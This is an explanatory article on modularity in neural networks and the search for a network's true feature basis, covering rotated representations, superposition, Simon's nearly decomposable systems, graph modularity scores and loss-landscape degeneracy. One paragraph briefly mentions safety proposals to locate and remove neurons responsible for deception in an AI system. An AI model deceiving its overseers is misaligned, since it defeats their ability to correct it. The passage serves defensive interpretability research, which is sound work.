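# Modularity in neural networks, interpretability and the idea of a true feature basis

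## Neurons, directions, features and modules

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers a little at a time until the outputs suit the task. Nobody picks the final values by hand, so even the people who train a network usually do not know how it reaches its answers. Interpretability is the study of how networks do this. Researchers in the field have long hoped that trained networks are modular, meaning that they divide into parts that do different jobs and interact little, because a person could then study each part alone.

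The word "modularity" has no settled meaning. In their survey *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) found that definitions across the sciences share only the idea that a modular thing can be divided into smaller things. Different authors add different requirements, such as that the parts act independently, that each has its own function, or that an engineer can replace one without changing the others. Below, a module means a part of a network whose elements interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest. This definition leaves open what the elements are, and much of the disagreement is about that question.

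### Layers, activations and directions

Most neural networks are made of layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list. Each number in the output is the activation of one neuron, and the whole list is the activation vector.

The simplest kind of layer works in two steps. First, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and adds a constant. The weights form a matrix W with one row per neuron, so an incoming vector x becomes Wx + c. The layer then applies a fixed function σ, called the nonlinearity or activation function, to each sum separately. Common choices are ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Without a nonlinearity there would be little point in having several layers, because multiplying by two matrices in turn is the same as multiplying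 by a single matrix. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, contains blocks of this kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives their form as W₂σ(W₁h + c₁) + c₂, where h is the incoming vector.

An activation vector of n numbers is a point in the layer's n-dimensional activation space, which has one axis for each neuron. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as "equal parts of neuron 1 and neuron 2". A basis is a set of n independent directions, and every activation vector can be written as a combination of them in exactly one way. The neuron axes are one of infinitely many bases. A change of basis gives a point new coordinates but doesn't move it.

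### Two quantities in two neurons

Suppose a network has to carry two unrelated quantities through a layer of two neurons. Let a be how strongly an image suggests a car, and b how strongly it suggests a cat. The obvious arrangement gives each quantity a neuron. But suppose that training ended somewhere else, with the activations

h₁ = (a + b)/√2 and h₂ = (a − b)/√2.

No information is lost, because the next layer can use ordinary weighted sums to recover a as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b as (h₁ − h₂)/√2. For example, if a = 3 and b = 1, the neurons hold about 2.83 and 1.41, and the next layer can recover 3 and 1.

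When inspected one at a time, however, both neurons look polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Neuron 1 goes up for both cars and cats, while neuron 2 goes up for cars and down for cats. Ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes, does not separate the two quantities either, because setting either neuron to zero distorts both.

Rotating the two axes 45 degrees clockwise gives each quantity its own axis. The first new axis points along (1/√2, −1/√2), and the coordinate along it is (h₁ − h₂)/√2, which is b. The second points along (1/√2, 1/√2), and its coordinate is a. Ablating either coordinate in the same way as before affects only that quantity.

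| Set to zero | The next layer's a | The next layer's b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coordinate along (1/√2, −1/√2) | 3 | 0 |
| Coordinate along (1/√2, 1/√2) | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show a double dissociation, in which removing each part harms a different function and leaves the other intact. Neuroscientists have long treated this pattern as the best evidence that two functions rely on separate machinery. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes the modules as having been there all along, "simply rotated off the coordinate axes".

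The connections also depend on the choice of axes. When the two neurons are the nodes, each quantity connects to both neurons and each neuron connects to every output, all with strength 0.71, so the layer can't be split into separate parts without cutting connections. The same layer becomes two separate chains, with connections of strength 1, when the rotated coordinates are the nodes.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) analysed a similar example in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Their network computes a logical "and", so its output should be positive only when both inputs are 1. Two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees, and the output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8. To test whether neuron 1 stands for the first input, one can copy its value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). If it does, the answer should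 flip to "true", but the output is −0.26, which still means "false". The same swap succeeds after the hidden values are rotated back by 20 degrees. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the first, negative result was spurious because it rested on an arbitrary choice of basis.

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representation, which uses one unit for each entity, with distributed representation, in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. They considered distributed representation compatible with specialized brain regions. Mental images and sentence structures would occupy different modules, while two mental images would be different patterns within the same module.

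### When the neurons are special

The axes in the example can be chosen freely only because it is linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the general argument. If we multiply the activations by any invertible matrix M and the next weight matrix by its inverse M⁻¹, the two changes cancel, because W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁). The network's outputs stay the same even though the activation vectors change. Nothing in the network's behaviour favours the old axes over the new ones, so Elhage and colleagues say such a space has no privileged basis.

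A nonlinearity that acts neuron by neuron breaks this symmetry, because rotating and then applying σ generally gives a different result from applying σ and then rotating. (For ReLU, the only changes that still cancel are reordering the neurons and rescaling each by a positive factor.) Suppose the two-neuron layer has a ReLU on each neuron, with a = 1 and b = 3. The values before the ReLU are 2.83 and −1.41. The ReLU sets the second to zero, so the next layer recovers 2 and 2 instead of 1 and 3. If each quantity had its own neuron, both would pass through unchanged. Training is therefore under some pressure to align the quantities with individual neurons, and in this sense the neuron axes form a privileged basis.

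A transformer contains spaces of both kinds. Inside the blocks described above, the nonlinearity singles out the neurons. The residual stream runs between the blocks and is a running total to which every component adds its output. Barez and colleagues note that no operation singles out the axes of the residual stream.

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether the nonlinearity itself, rather than something else about neurons, makes activations line up with particular directions. He designed activation functions that act along directions other than the neuron axes, and used them to train small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. In one network with 24 neurons and 48 such directions, the activations clustered around the chosen directions after training but not before. Bird found no clustering around the neuron axes when the activation function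 favoured other directions. This is good evidence that the activation function causes the clustering, since he deliberately removed other likely influences, such as normalization. It is weaker evidence about large networks, where those influences are all present at once. Even in the small networks, the activations seemed to gather around only some of the favoured directions. Elhage and colleagues similarly caution that a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron has a meaning, but that features often still fail to line up with neurons.

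### What counts as a feature

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, even if people have no word for it. Most researchers take it to be a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues allow other geometric shapes, and they add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour associated with it.

The researchers who rely most on the term "feature" acknowledge that it is hard to define. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) objects to calling any function of the input a feature, because then every mixture of features would be one too, and a "car and cat detector" would count as a feature just as much as a car detector. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes. He also tentatively suggests that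 they are whatever a network would give a neuron to if it had enough neurons. Elhage and colleagues wrote with a version of this last definition in mind, but warned against settling on a definition too early.

None of these wordings gives a method for finding the features of a particular network. In the two-neuron layer, we at least have reason to prefer a and b to the mixtures, because the next layer reads them out separately. If the next layer had used a + b for one purpose and a − b for another, the neurons would have been the right axes. This is why the definition includes the word "uses".

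The example also shows that neurons can be polysemantic even when there are as many neurons as features, because the feature directions may not line up with the neuron axes. A second explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves establish superposition.

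### Built in or emergent, structural or functional

Designers build some modularity into networks. Sun and Guyon list layers, repeated blocks and mixtures of experts, in which a gating network sends each input to a few of several subnetworks. Such a design sets the boundaries between modules but doesn't determine what happens inside them. For example, the gate in a mixture of experts may end up sending every input to the same few subnetworks, leaving the others unused.

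Emergent modularity develops during training without being imposed by the network's architecture. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of image networks that Dobs and colleagues trained on both faces and objects, which split into two subnetworks, one for each task. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes an intermediate case, a training method that routes each input to a few groups of neurons so that the groups compete for inputs and specialize.

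Modularity can also be classified by the evidence for it. Structural modularity is identified from the pattern of connections or weights, and functional modularity from what breaks when a part is removed. In a functionally modular network, each part supports its own function. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether function can be inferred from structure in a case that should have favoured the inference. They built a network from two groups of 25 neurons and showed each group its own image of a handwritten digit. Each group had to recognize its own digit, and the groups needed to share only about one bit, on whether the digits were odd or even. They then varied the number of connections between the groups.

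The groups specialized only weakly, even when the structural modularity score was above 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5 for this design. At a score of 0.4, about one in nine of the possible connections between the groups is present. Specialization rose sharply only when these connections had nearly disappeared. In further runs, it also depended on how separable the two inputs were and on how scarce neurons and connections were. This toy network is enough to refute the claim that structural modularity guarantees functional specialization.

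A network can also have functional modules without visible structural ones, as the two-neuron layer showed. Saha and colleagues therefore distinguish three grades of functional modularity, by what it takes to expose the parts: sorting the neurons into groups, rotating the space, or applying a more general linear map that may also stretch and skew it within limits. These grades can give different results for the same trained network. In a tanh network that had learned 11 cognitive tasks, their score for double dissociation between two unrelated tasks was 0.00 for groups of neurons and 0.37 after a rotation.

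### Two questions and five views

A network might have parts that people can understand separately without having one correct set of them, because it could divide in several equally good ways. It might also have a single correct division whose parts make no sense to anyone. The supposed correct set is called the network's true features or true feature basis, meaning the units in which the network itself computes, regardless of which units the analyst prefers.

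Olah compares understanding a neural network to recovering a computer program from its binary code. A program written as one giant function is hard to read, but one whose memory does not divide into meaningful variables is far harder. By this analogy, understanding a network requires finding its features, and modularity then makes the network easier to understand.

Researchers have given five main answers to the two questions. Some hold that people can understand a network as groups of neurons, each with its own function. Others think that a network computes in its own basis, which analysis can recover and in which the parts interact little. Supporters of superposition believe that features outnumber dimensions, so the true units are a large collection of overlapping directions. A fourth group thinks the parts are simple pieces of the weights that add up to the weight matrices. A fifth proposes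 training networks to be modular instead of relying on what ordinary training produces.

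## The view that a network can be understood as groups of neurons

The simplest of the five views treats neurons as the basic elements and looks for modules made of them. People who hold this view can accept that many single neurons are hard to interpret, because they expect a group to have a clear function even where its members don't. Neuroscientists can similarly say what a brain region is for without knowing what each cell in it does.

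### From the parts to the whole

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) argue in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that a modular system lets people inspect its modules one at a time and "combine their understanding of each into an understanding of the entire system".

In practice, an analyst would study one group of neurons at a time and ignore the others. She would record the signals that enter and leave the group (its interface) and work out the rule that connects them. If the group turned out to detect wheels, the sentence "the output is high when the picture contains a wheel" could stand in for all the weights inside. After describing every group, she would connect the descriptions the way the network connects the groups, and use the result to predict what the whole network does.

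Dividing a network into groups could reduce the number of interactions to examine. Any two neurons might interact, so 100 neurons give 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Ten closed groups of ten have 45 pairs each, or 450 in all. The links between groups also need describing. If one description is enough for each of the 45 pairs of groups, the total is 495, a tenth of the original number.

Smaller groups are not always better. Fifty groups of two leave only 50 pairs of neurons inside the groups, but create 1,225 pairs of groups. In a large network, it would make more sense to combine groups into larger groups, and those into even larger ones.

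Counting only pairs of neurons understates how much work grouping saves, because the effect of one neuron can depend on many others at once. If every neuron were either on or off, 100 neurons would have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, or about 10³⁰. If an analyst could divide them into ten groups of ten and study each group separately, each would have 1,024 states, for a total of 10,240.

The argument assumes that the interfaces between groups are narrow. If every neuron in a group sent its own signal to every neuron in the other groups, an analyst would again have to consider all 4,500 pairs between groups. The argument also assumes that the groups she finds are the ones that perform the functions. If she finds them from the weights, structure has to match function, and Béna and Goodman showed with a toy network that the match can be poor. Finally, the argument assumes that someone can say what each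 group does. A group might have a narrow interface and its own function, but if that function corresponded to no human concept, the group's description would be a table of numbers.

### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

Before today's neural networks existed, Simon (1962) made this argument about complex systems in general, including companies, cells, molecules and books, in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible.

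His main example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the temperature at first varies widely between cubicles. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

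We can write the rates of heat flow as a matrix with one row and one column for each cubicle. If we list the cubicles room by room, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small ε. Simon cites a proof that in any system with such a matrix, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short periods and depends on them only in an aggregate way over long periods. Once the temperatures within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

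This second property makes a description by interfaces possible. Simon notes that we can usually study how two large molecules interact without following how each nucleus in one affects each nucleus in the other. He adds that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all imaginable systems, although they are common in nature.

The proof does not apply directly to neural networks. Heat flow evens out temperature differences, so a weak link between two rooms has a small effect for a long time. A neuron with a threshold can turn a small difference in its input into a large difference in its output, so one weak connection may carry the signal that decides the network's answer. Near-decomposability of the weights therefore makes it plausible that the groups work separately, but experiments are needed to confirm this.

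Simon also raised a doubt that applies to interpretability. We may understand much of the world because it is built from nearly separate parts, or it may only seem to be built that way because we fail to observe and understand systems that aren't. He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth. The second is a real worry for neural networks, because researchers naturally report the groups whose function they could describe.

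### What people hope to do with modules

Filan and colleagues define "clusterability" as how well a network's neurons divide into groups based on the learned weights, deliberately leaving out the data and the activations. They found that trained image networks are often more clusterable than chance would predict, and they claim only that this gives "hope that networks are also in some sense modular".

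If a network's groups of neurons have separate functions, engineers might be able to use them long before anyone understands how they work. One proposal in AI safety is to find the neurons responsible for an unwanted trait, such as deception, and set their weights to zero. Further training would then restore any useful abilities the network had lost, ideally without bringing back the trait. Another version is to train a system to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehaviour is concentrated in a module that engineers can remove.

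These plans are speculative, but they don't require a full explanation of the network, only knowledge of what a module does and that nothing else depends on it. The second condition is demanding, as an older debate about the human mind shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes the strict notion of a module that the philosopher Jerry Fodor introduced in 1983. The most important of the nine typical features he listed is informational encapsulation: a module cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind. This would explain why two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after we have measured them and found them equal.

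A group of neurons can be a module in the weaker sense without being encapsulated. But removing a module safely requires something close to another item on Fodor's list, that damage to one system leaves the others working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links this to strong localization, where a system occupies a limited piece of circuitry that serves no other system. If a small piece of circuitry instead serves several functions, cutting it out would destroy all of them.

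A third group of researchers wants to know when modules appear. The forum series *Selection Theorems* came out of a project that John Wentworth mentored at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. A selection theorem would state the conditions under which a process such as evolution or training favours a certain property, in this case modularity. The team suspected that modules might correspond to the abstractions a network uses. It also wondered whether the right training could put an agent's goals in a separate module, where people could inspect them.

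### Why a network might become modular

Ordinary training rewards a network for good outputs, and a tangled network's outputs can be just as good as a modular one's, so there must be some further reason to expect modules. Most of the candidate reasons come from biology, where modularity is widespread. *Evolution of Modularity* gives examples: parts of proteins keep working when fused to other proteins, and changes to particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. But genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution on a computer by copying, mutating and selecting designs, usually produce tangled designs.

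Simon's explanation was that modular things are quicker to build. He imagined two watchmakers who make watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. One builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so he loses little work when interrupted. The other has to start again whenever he puts down an unfinished watch. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

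A similar example is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A blind search would take fifty billion billion attempts on average, but if each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500. Both examples show why separable problems are easier to solve by trial and error. Training a neural network is not much like either one, because it adjusts all the weights together and does not lose its progress when interrupted.

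#### Changing goals

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that modularity arises when goals change but keep the same subproblems. In one of their experiments, small networks evolved to process input from an artificial retina four pixels wide and two pixels high. The networks had to recognize certain patterns on the left half and certain patterns on the right. The goal kept switching between detecting whether both halves contained such a pattern and detecting whether either did.

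The networks that evolved under a fixed goal were tangled, but under the switching goal Kashtan and Alon got networks with one module for each half of the retina and a small final part that combined the two outputs. Such a network can adapt to a switch by changing only the final part. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later gave a model of the process simple enough to solve mathematically. The model also suggests why evolution can be much faster under changing goals than under a constant one.

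It is unclear how general the effect is. When the AI Safety Camp team tried to repeat the retina experiment, its networks did not become modular under either fixed or switching goals. Changing the mutation rate, the population size and the method of selection did not help. The team used simpler rules for choosing parents than the original experiment did, so this was not an exact repetition, but a general cause of modularity ought to work despite such differences.

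This failure may occur because switching between the same two goals favours networks that are fine-tuned for that switch, and these need not be modular. Drawing from a large set of goals with the same subproblems would prevent that fine-tuning. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes another failure, in which modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters in simulations of gene networks with alternating targets.

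#### The cost of connections

A second explanation is that nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, so evolution favours short, sparse wiring. A network wired this way may turn out modular as a side effect. Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested this in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), using the same retina problem but keeping the goal fixed. They ran 50 trials in which selection favoured only performance, and 50 in which it also favoured less wiring. In the second set, wiring affected selection only a quarter of the time, so performance still mattered more.

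After 25,000 generations, the typical network with a wiring cost scored 0.42 on Q, a measure of modularity explained below, compared with 0.18 for the typical network without one. Clune and colleagues then split each network into the two groups that gave the highest Q. The left and right inputs fell into different groups in 56% of the trials with a wiring cost and in none of the others. The networks with a wiring cost also performed slightly better at the task and adapted faster. When the goal changed from "both halves" to "either half", they needed a median of 3 generations to reach perfect performance again, compared with 65 for the others.

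This evidence is stronger than the evidence for changing goals. Clune and colleagues got similar results on logic problems, and also when the cost depended on the number of connections instead of their length. A separate group found the same effect in computer chip design.

However, one of Clune and colleagues' control experiments counts against inferring function from structure. They gave networks a task with no separate parts, which was to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on. A penalty on wiring made the networks more modular here too, although less so than on the original problem. So the penalty alone can produce groups in the graph, even when the task doesn't divide into parts. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* similarly concludes that the modules visible in cells' protein networks may be a by-product of evolution with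 no function of their own.

Artificial networks are under no pressure to limit their wiring unless a designer adds it. In a fully connected layer, every neuron is linked to every neuron in the next layer, and none is closer than any other. Designers can create such pressure by pruning, which means removing weak connections during training. Filan and colleagues pruned many of their networks for this reason.

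### Two scores for a graph

Researchers usually measure structural modularity by treating the network as a graph and scoring the best way to divide it. The most common score is Q. It compares the number of edges inside the groups with the number we would expect if the edges were rewired at random:

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m).

Here m is the number of edges, kᵢ is the number of edges at node i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of nodes in the same group, including each node paired with itself. The result equals the sum, over all groups, of the fraction of all edges that lie inside the group minus the square of the group's share of all edge ends.

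Two triangles joined by a single edge form a graph with six nodes, seven edges and 14 edge ends. If each triangle is a group, each contains three of the seven edges and seven of the 14 edge ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) ≈ 0.36. Two equal groups with no edge between them would score 0.5, the maximum for any division into two.

Filan and colleagues use another score, the normalized cut. For each group X, it divides the weight of the edges that leave the group by the total weight of all the edge ends in the group, known as its volume, and then adds up the fractions:

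n-cut = Σ W(X, rest) / vol(X).

Low values mean good divisions. Each triangle has seven edge ends, one of which belongs to the joining edge, so the cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29.

| Division of the two triangles | Q | Normalized cut |
|---|---|---|
| Each triangle is a group | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| The two outer corners of one triangle, and the other four nodes | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| The triangles swap the two nodes that join them | −0.21 | 1.43 |
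| All six nodes in one group | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, everything is in a single group. No edges leave it, so its normalized cut is zero, the best possible score. The number of groups therefore has to be fixed in advance when using the cut, and Filan and colleagues mostly chose 12. A single group has a Q of zero, and higher values of Q are better, so Q can also be used to choose the number of groups.

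Filan and colleagues also explain the cut in terms of probability. If we pick a group at random and then pick one of its edge ends, with heavier edges more likely, the probability that the edge leads out of the group is the cut divided by the number of groups. For the triangles this is 0.29/2, or about one in seven. Before training, the fully connected networks in their study had cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 for 12 groups, so on average about 86% of a group's connection weight led out of it.

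Researchers have turned networks into graphs by making each neuron a node and using the absolute value of each weight as the strength of the edge between the two neurons it connects. Finding the exact division with the lowest cut takes too long, so they used spectral clustering, a standard method that finds a good division quickly.

### What the weights leave out

The graph leaves out parts of the network, including the biases, which are the constants that each neuron adds to its weighted sum. A ReLU neuron with one input between 0 and 1, a weight of 5 and a bias of −10 always outputs zero, because its sum is never above −5. Both scores would still count a connection of strength 5, although no information passes through it.

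Connections can also cancel each other out. If two neurons always have the same value and feed a third with weights of 1 and −1, they have no combined effect on it, but the absolute values of the weights add up to 2. Rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves the network's outputs unchanged if the next layer compensates, but it makes some edges in the graph stronger and others weaker, so it may change the best division into groups.

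The AI Safety Camp team concluded that a good measure of modularity should depend on how information moves through the network. In early trials, the team found that a graph built from weights and one built from derivatives, which measure how much one neuron's value changes when another's does, could lead to different conclusions about whether a network was modular.

Mutual information is a natural place to start. It measures, in bits, how much the value of one variable reveals about another:

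I(B; C) = Σ P(b, c) log₂ [P(b, c) / (P(b)P(c))].

Measuring information in bits has an advantage over counting the numbers that pass along a connection. A neuron may react only to whether a signal is above zero. It then receives 1 bit if the signal is above zero for half of all inputs, but only 0.47 bits if this happens for nine inputs in ten, even though the connection carries one number in both cases.

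Two parts of a network can share information without exchanging any. For example, a network might count the ducks and the shadows in a picture using two separate sets of neurons. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts tend to rise together and the mutual information between them is high. A measure based on mutual information would show a link between these unconnected modules because their shared input is a confounder.

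Subtracting the information that both parts share with the input does not solve the problem, because the result is always zero, even where one part depends heavily on the other. The input determines everything inside a network, so once we know the input, observing one part adds no information about the other. Suppose that B factorizes a large number and passes the factors to C. C relies on B for the factors, although in principle it could have computed them from the same number.

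### Information under intervention

The team's solution was to change B and see what happens to C. First one runs the network on the data as usual and records how often B takes each value. Then one runs it again, but sets B to values drawn at random with those same frequencies, regardless of the input. The proposed measure is

I(B → C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(B = b)) log₂ [P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c)],

where do(B = b) means that the experimenter has forced B to take the value b. If forcing B makes no difference to C, the two probabilities in the fraction are equal and the result is zero.

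For example, let the input A be a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and let B copy A. The table compares four things C might do, with P(c) taken from the ordinary runs.

| What C does | Mutual information of B and C | Under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Copies A and ignores B | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Copies B | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Outputs 1 only if A and B are both 1 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Outputs 1 only if A and B differ | 0 bits | Infinite |

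Unlike ordinary mutual information, the new measure can tell the first three cases apart, but it fails on the last row. In ordinary runs A and B never differ, so C is always 0 and P(c) is zero for c = 1. Forcing B can make C equal 1, and the formula then divides by zero. Taking P(c) from the intervention runs instead would give 0 bits, which is also wrong because C depends on B. The measure would need some repair before it could handle connections that normally cancel.

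The team offered the formula as a first step. They had no proof that it was the right measure and had tried it only on a thought experiment with coin tosses. They were also unsure how to apply it to modules that span several layers, where information can pass in both directions.

To turn this into a modularity score, one would divide the network into two parts in every possible way and measure the information exchanged between them each time. The division with the least exchange gives the modules. The score is the average exchange over all divisions divided by this minimum, so it is high when the parts exchange far less information in the best division than in a typical one. Uneven divisions would need some correction, since a part with two neurons can't send much information. The team had not decided what correction to use or how many modules to look for.

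The amount of computation is another obstacle. There are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide 100 neurons into two groups, and each would need its own set of runs. The team suggested estimating the average from a random sample of divisions and using a search algorithm to find the minimum.

A better measure would still not settle which elements to group. In the two-neuron layer described earlier, measuring the exchange between neurons more accurately would not reveal the two separate chains. The team came to doubt that neurons were the right elements because so many are polysemantic. It considered defining modules as subspaces of activation space, which would allow axes other than individual neurons, but had only begun to work out the idea.

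## The view that a network computes in a basis of its own

Another response to polysemantic neurons is to keep looking for modules but change the coordinates, as in the two-neuron layer. On this view, the neurons are the wrong axes for most layers of a trained network, and each of these layers has better ones. In the better coordinates, a typical quantity affects only a few quantities in the next layer, and modules hidden among the neurons become visible.

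### Rotating until the Jacobian is sparse

Garrett Baker proposed a direct way to look for such axes in 2022. He started from the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of a layer's output i with respect to its input j. In most layers nearly every entry is nonzero, so changing one activation changes almost every activation in the next layer.

Baker proposed inserting a rotation R and its inverse R⁻¹ between the activations and the next weight matrix, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If we count R as part of the activations and R⁻¹ as part of the next layer, we get new coordinates and a new Jacobian. We can then search for the rotation that makes the Jacobian sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero.

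To favor rotations that produce zeros, Baker minimized the score −Σ 1/(|x| + 0.1), where x runs over the entries. The sum of the squared entries would not work, because no rotation changes it. In the two-neuron layer, the four derivatives of a and b with respect to the neurons are all 0.71 or −0.71, so the score is −5.0. In the rotated coordinates, the entries are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the score falls to −21.8.

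He tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. He assumed the pixels were already good coordinates for the input. He then found a rotation for the first layer's outputs, kept it fixed while he found one for the second layer's, and continued this way through the network. In his early results, the middle layer's Jacobian became much sparser, while the first and last layers barely improved.

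A sparse Jacobian for a single input would be weak evidence that a network has meaningful parts, because rotating both the inputs and the outputs can make any matrix diagonal, so that each input affects only one output. The Jacobian also changes from one input to the next, because different neurons are on. Finding one rotation that makes the Jacobian sparse for most inputs would be stronger evidence. Baker planned to look for one, but worried about how much compute it would take to average over all the training data.

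Another researcher suggested a stricter test, which uses three successive layers, X, Y and Z. One search finds axes for Y that make the step from X to Y sparse, and a separate search finds axes for Y that make the step from Y to Z sparse. If Y has a basis of its own, the two searches should find nearly the same axes, even though they use different weights. There is no reason to expect a match if each search only makes the layer easier for people to interpret. In a layer of 100 neurons, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so a match across the whole basis would be hard to attribute to chance.

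Baker doubted that the axes would match, because he had tried the most obvious method and had not derived it from a principle. His one encouraging sign was that the best rotation for the last layer was no rotation. A mismatch would also be hard to interpret, because one layer could write its results along one set of axes while the next read them along another. Both sets could then arguably count as the layer's own.

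In the same discussion, Lucius Bushnaq, who later led the main attempt to find such a basis, said he wanted "the basis that network itself uses for thinking" and regarded any gain in readability as a side benefit. He conceded that "thinking" was a loose word for what a small vision network does. He aimed to find the elementary units of neural networks, prove theorems about them and eventually predict what networks learn. Others objected that superposition would rule out any such basis.

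Bushnaq aims to find the network's own basis, which requires a criterion for success that doesn't refer to people. Someone who wants a readable basis can instead check whether they understand the result.

### Parameters that make no difference

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) bases its criterion on degeneracy, the freedom to change a network's parameters without changing what it computes. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with very different weights, and someone who studies the weights directly will spend effort on differences that don't affect the function. A description that is the same for all equivalent networks would leave those differences out.

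Apollo Research, the AI safety organization where much of the team worked, gives another reason for this starting point. Training lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are, so the features a network learns must depend on how the loss varies with the parameters.

To measure degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues change the parameters of a trained network and record the average squared difference between the new outputs and the original ones. They call this the behavioral loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of all parameter settings whose behavioral loss is below ε. The effective parameter count is

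N_eff(ε) = 2ε · d/dε log V(ε).

If V is proportional to εᵏ, this formula gives 2k. For example, if the network has one parameter w and the loss is w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. V is then 2ε^(1/2), and the count is 1. With N such parameters, V is proportional to ε^(N/2), and the count is N. A parameter that has no effect doesn't change how V grows with ε, so it adds nothing to the count. A parameter that contributes w⁴ to the loss counts as a half.

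The formula comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Watanabe's learning coefficient λ is the limit of half this count as ε goes to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues keep ε above zero because a trained network contains small leftovers that they regard as noise. The choice of ε can change the count. If the loss is 0.01w² + w⁴, for example, the parameter counts as about 1 when ε is far below 0.0001 and about a half when ε is far above it. Bushnaq and colleagues leave open how to choose ε in general.

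They describe three sources of degeneracy and don't claim that the list is complete:

- Activations can be linearly dependent. If two neurons always have the same value on the training data, a neuron in the next layer that weights them by w₁ and w₂ depends only on w₁ + w₂. This leaves one free direction for each neuron in the next layer.
- Gradients can be linearly dependent. Suppose the outputs always respond equally to the weighted sums of two neurons. We can then raise a weight into one neuron and lower the matching weight into the other, and the effects cancel, at least for small changes.
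- ReLU neurons can be synchronized, meaning that they are on for exactly the same inputs. A ReLU that is on passes its value through unchanged, so a synchronized group behaves like a linear layer. We can mix the neurons' values and let the next layer undo the mixing. A group of s neurons gives up to s² free directions, although s of these are only the usual freedom to rescale a ReLU neuron.

### From free parameters to missing connections

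Removing degeneracy should shorten a network's description, but it is less obvious that it should also reveal modules. Bushnaq and colleagues sketch a proof of this link for fully connected ReLU networks. They consider two kinds of degeneracy, linearly dependent activations and synchronized neurons, and show how to turn each into a missing interaction.

Suppose that f₃, the value of neuron 3, always equals f₁ + f₂, the sum of the values of neurons 1 and 2. A neuron in the next layer computes w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃, which is the same as (w₁ + w₃)f₁ + (w₂ + w₃)f₂. If we use the new weights, nothing changes on the training data, but neuron 3 no longer connects to that neuron. If the next layer has 50 neurons, doing this for each of them uses 50 free directions to remove 50 connections.

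Suppose three neurons are synchronized, so the ReLU either passes on all three values or sets all three to zero. A linear change of coordinates within the group then has the same effect before the ReLU as after it. We can therefore multiply the group by the inverse of the 3 × 3 block of weights that connects it to three neurons in the previous layer, and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. The block then has three weights of 1 and six of 0. The number of zeros matches the freedom in the change of coordinates, which has nine free directions, three of which only rescale a neuron.

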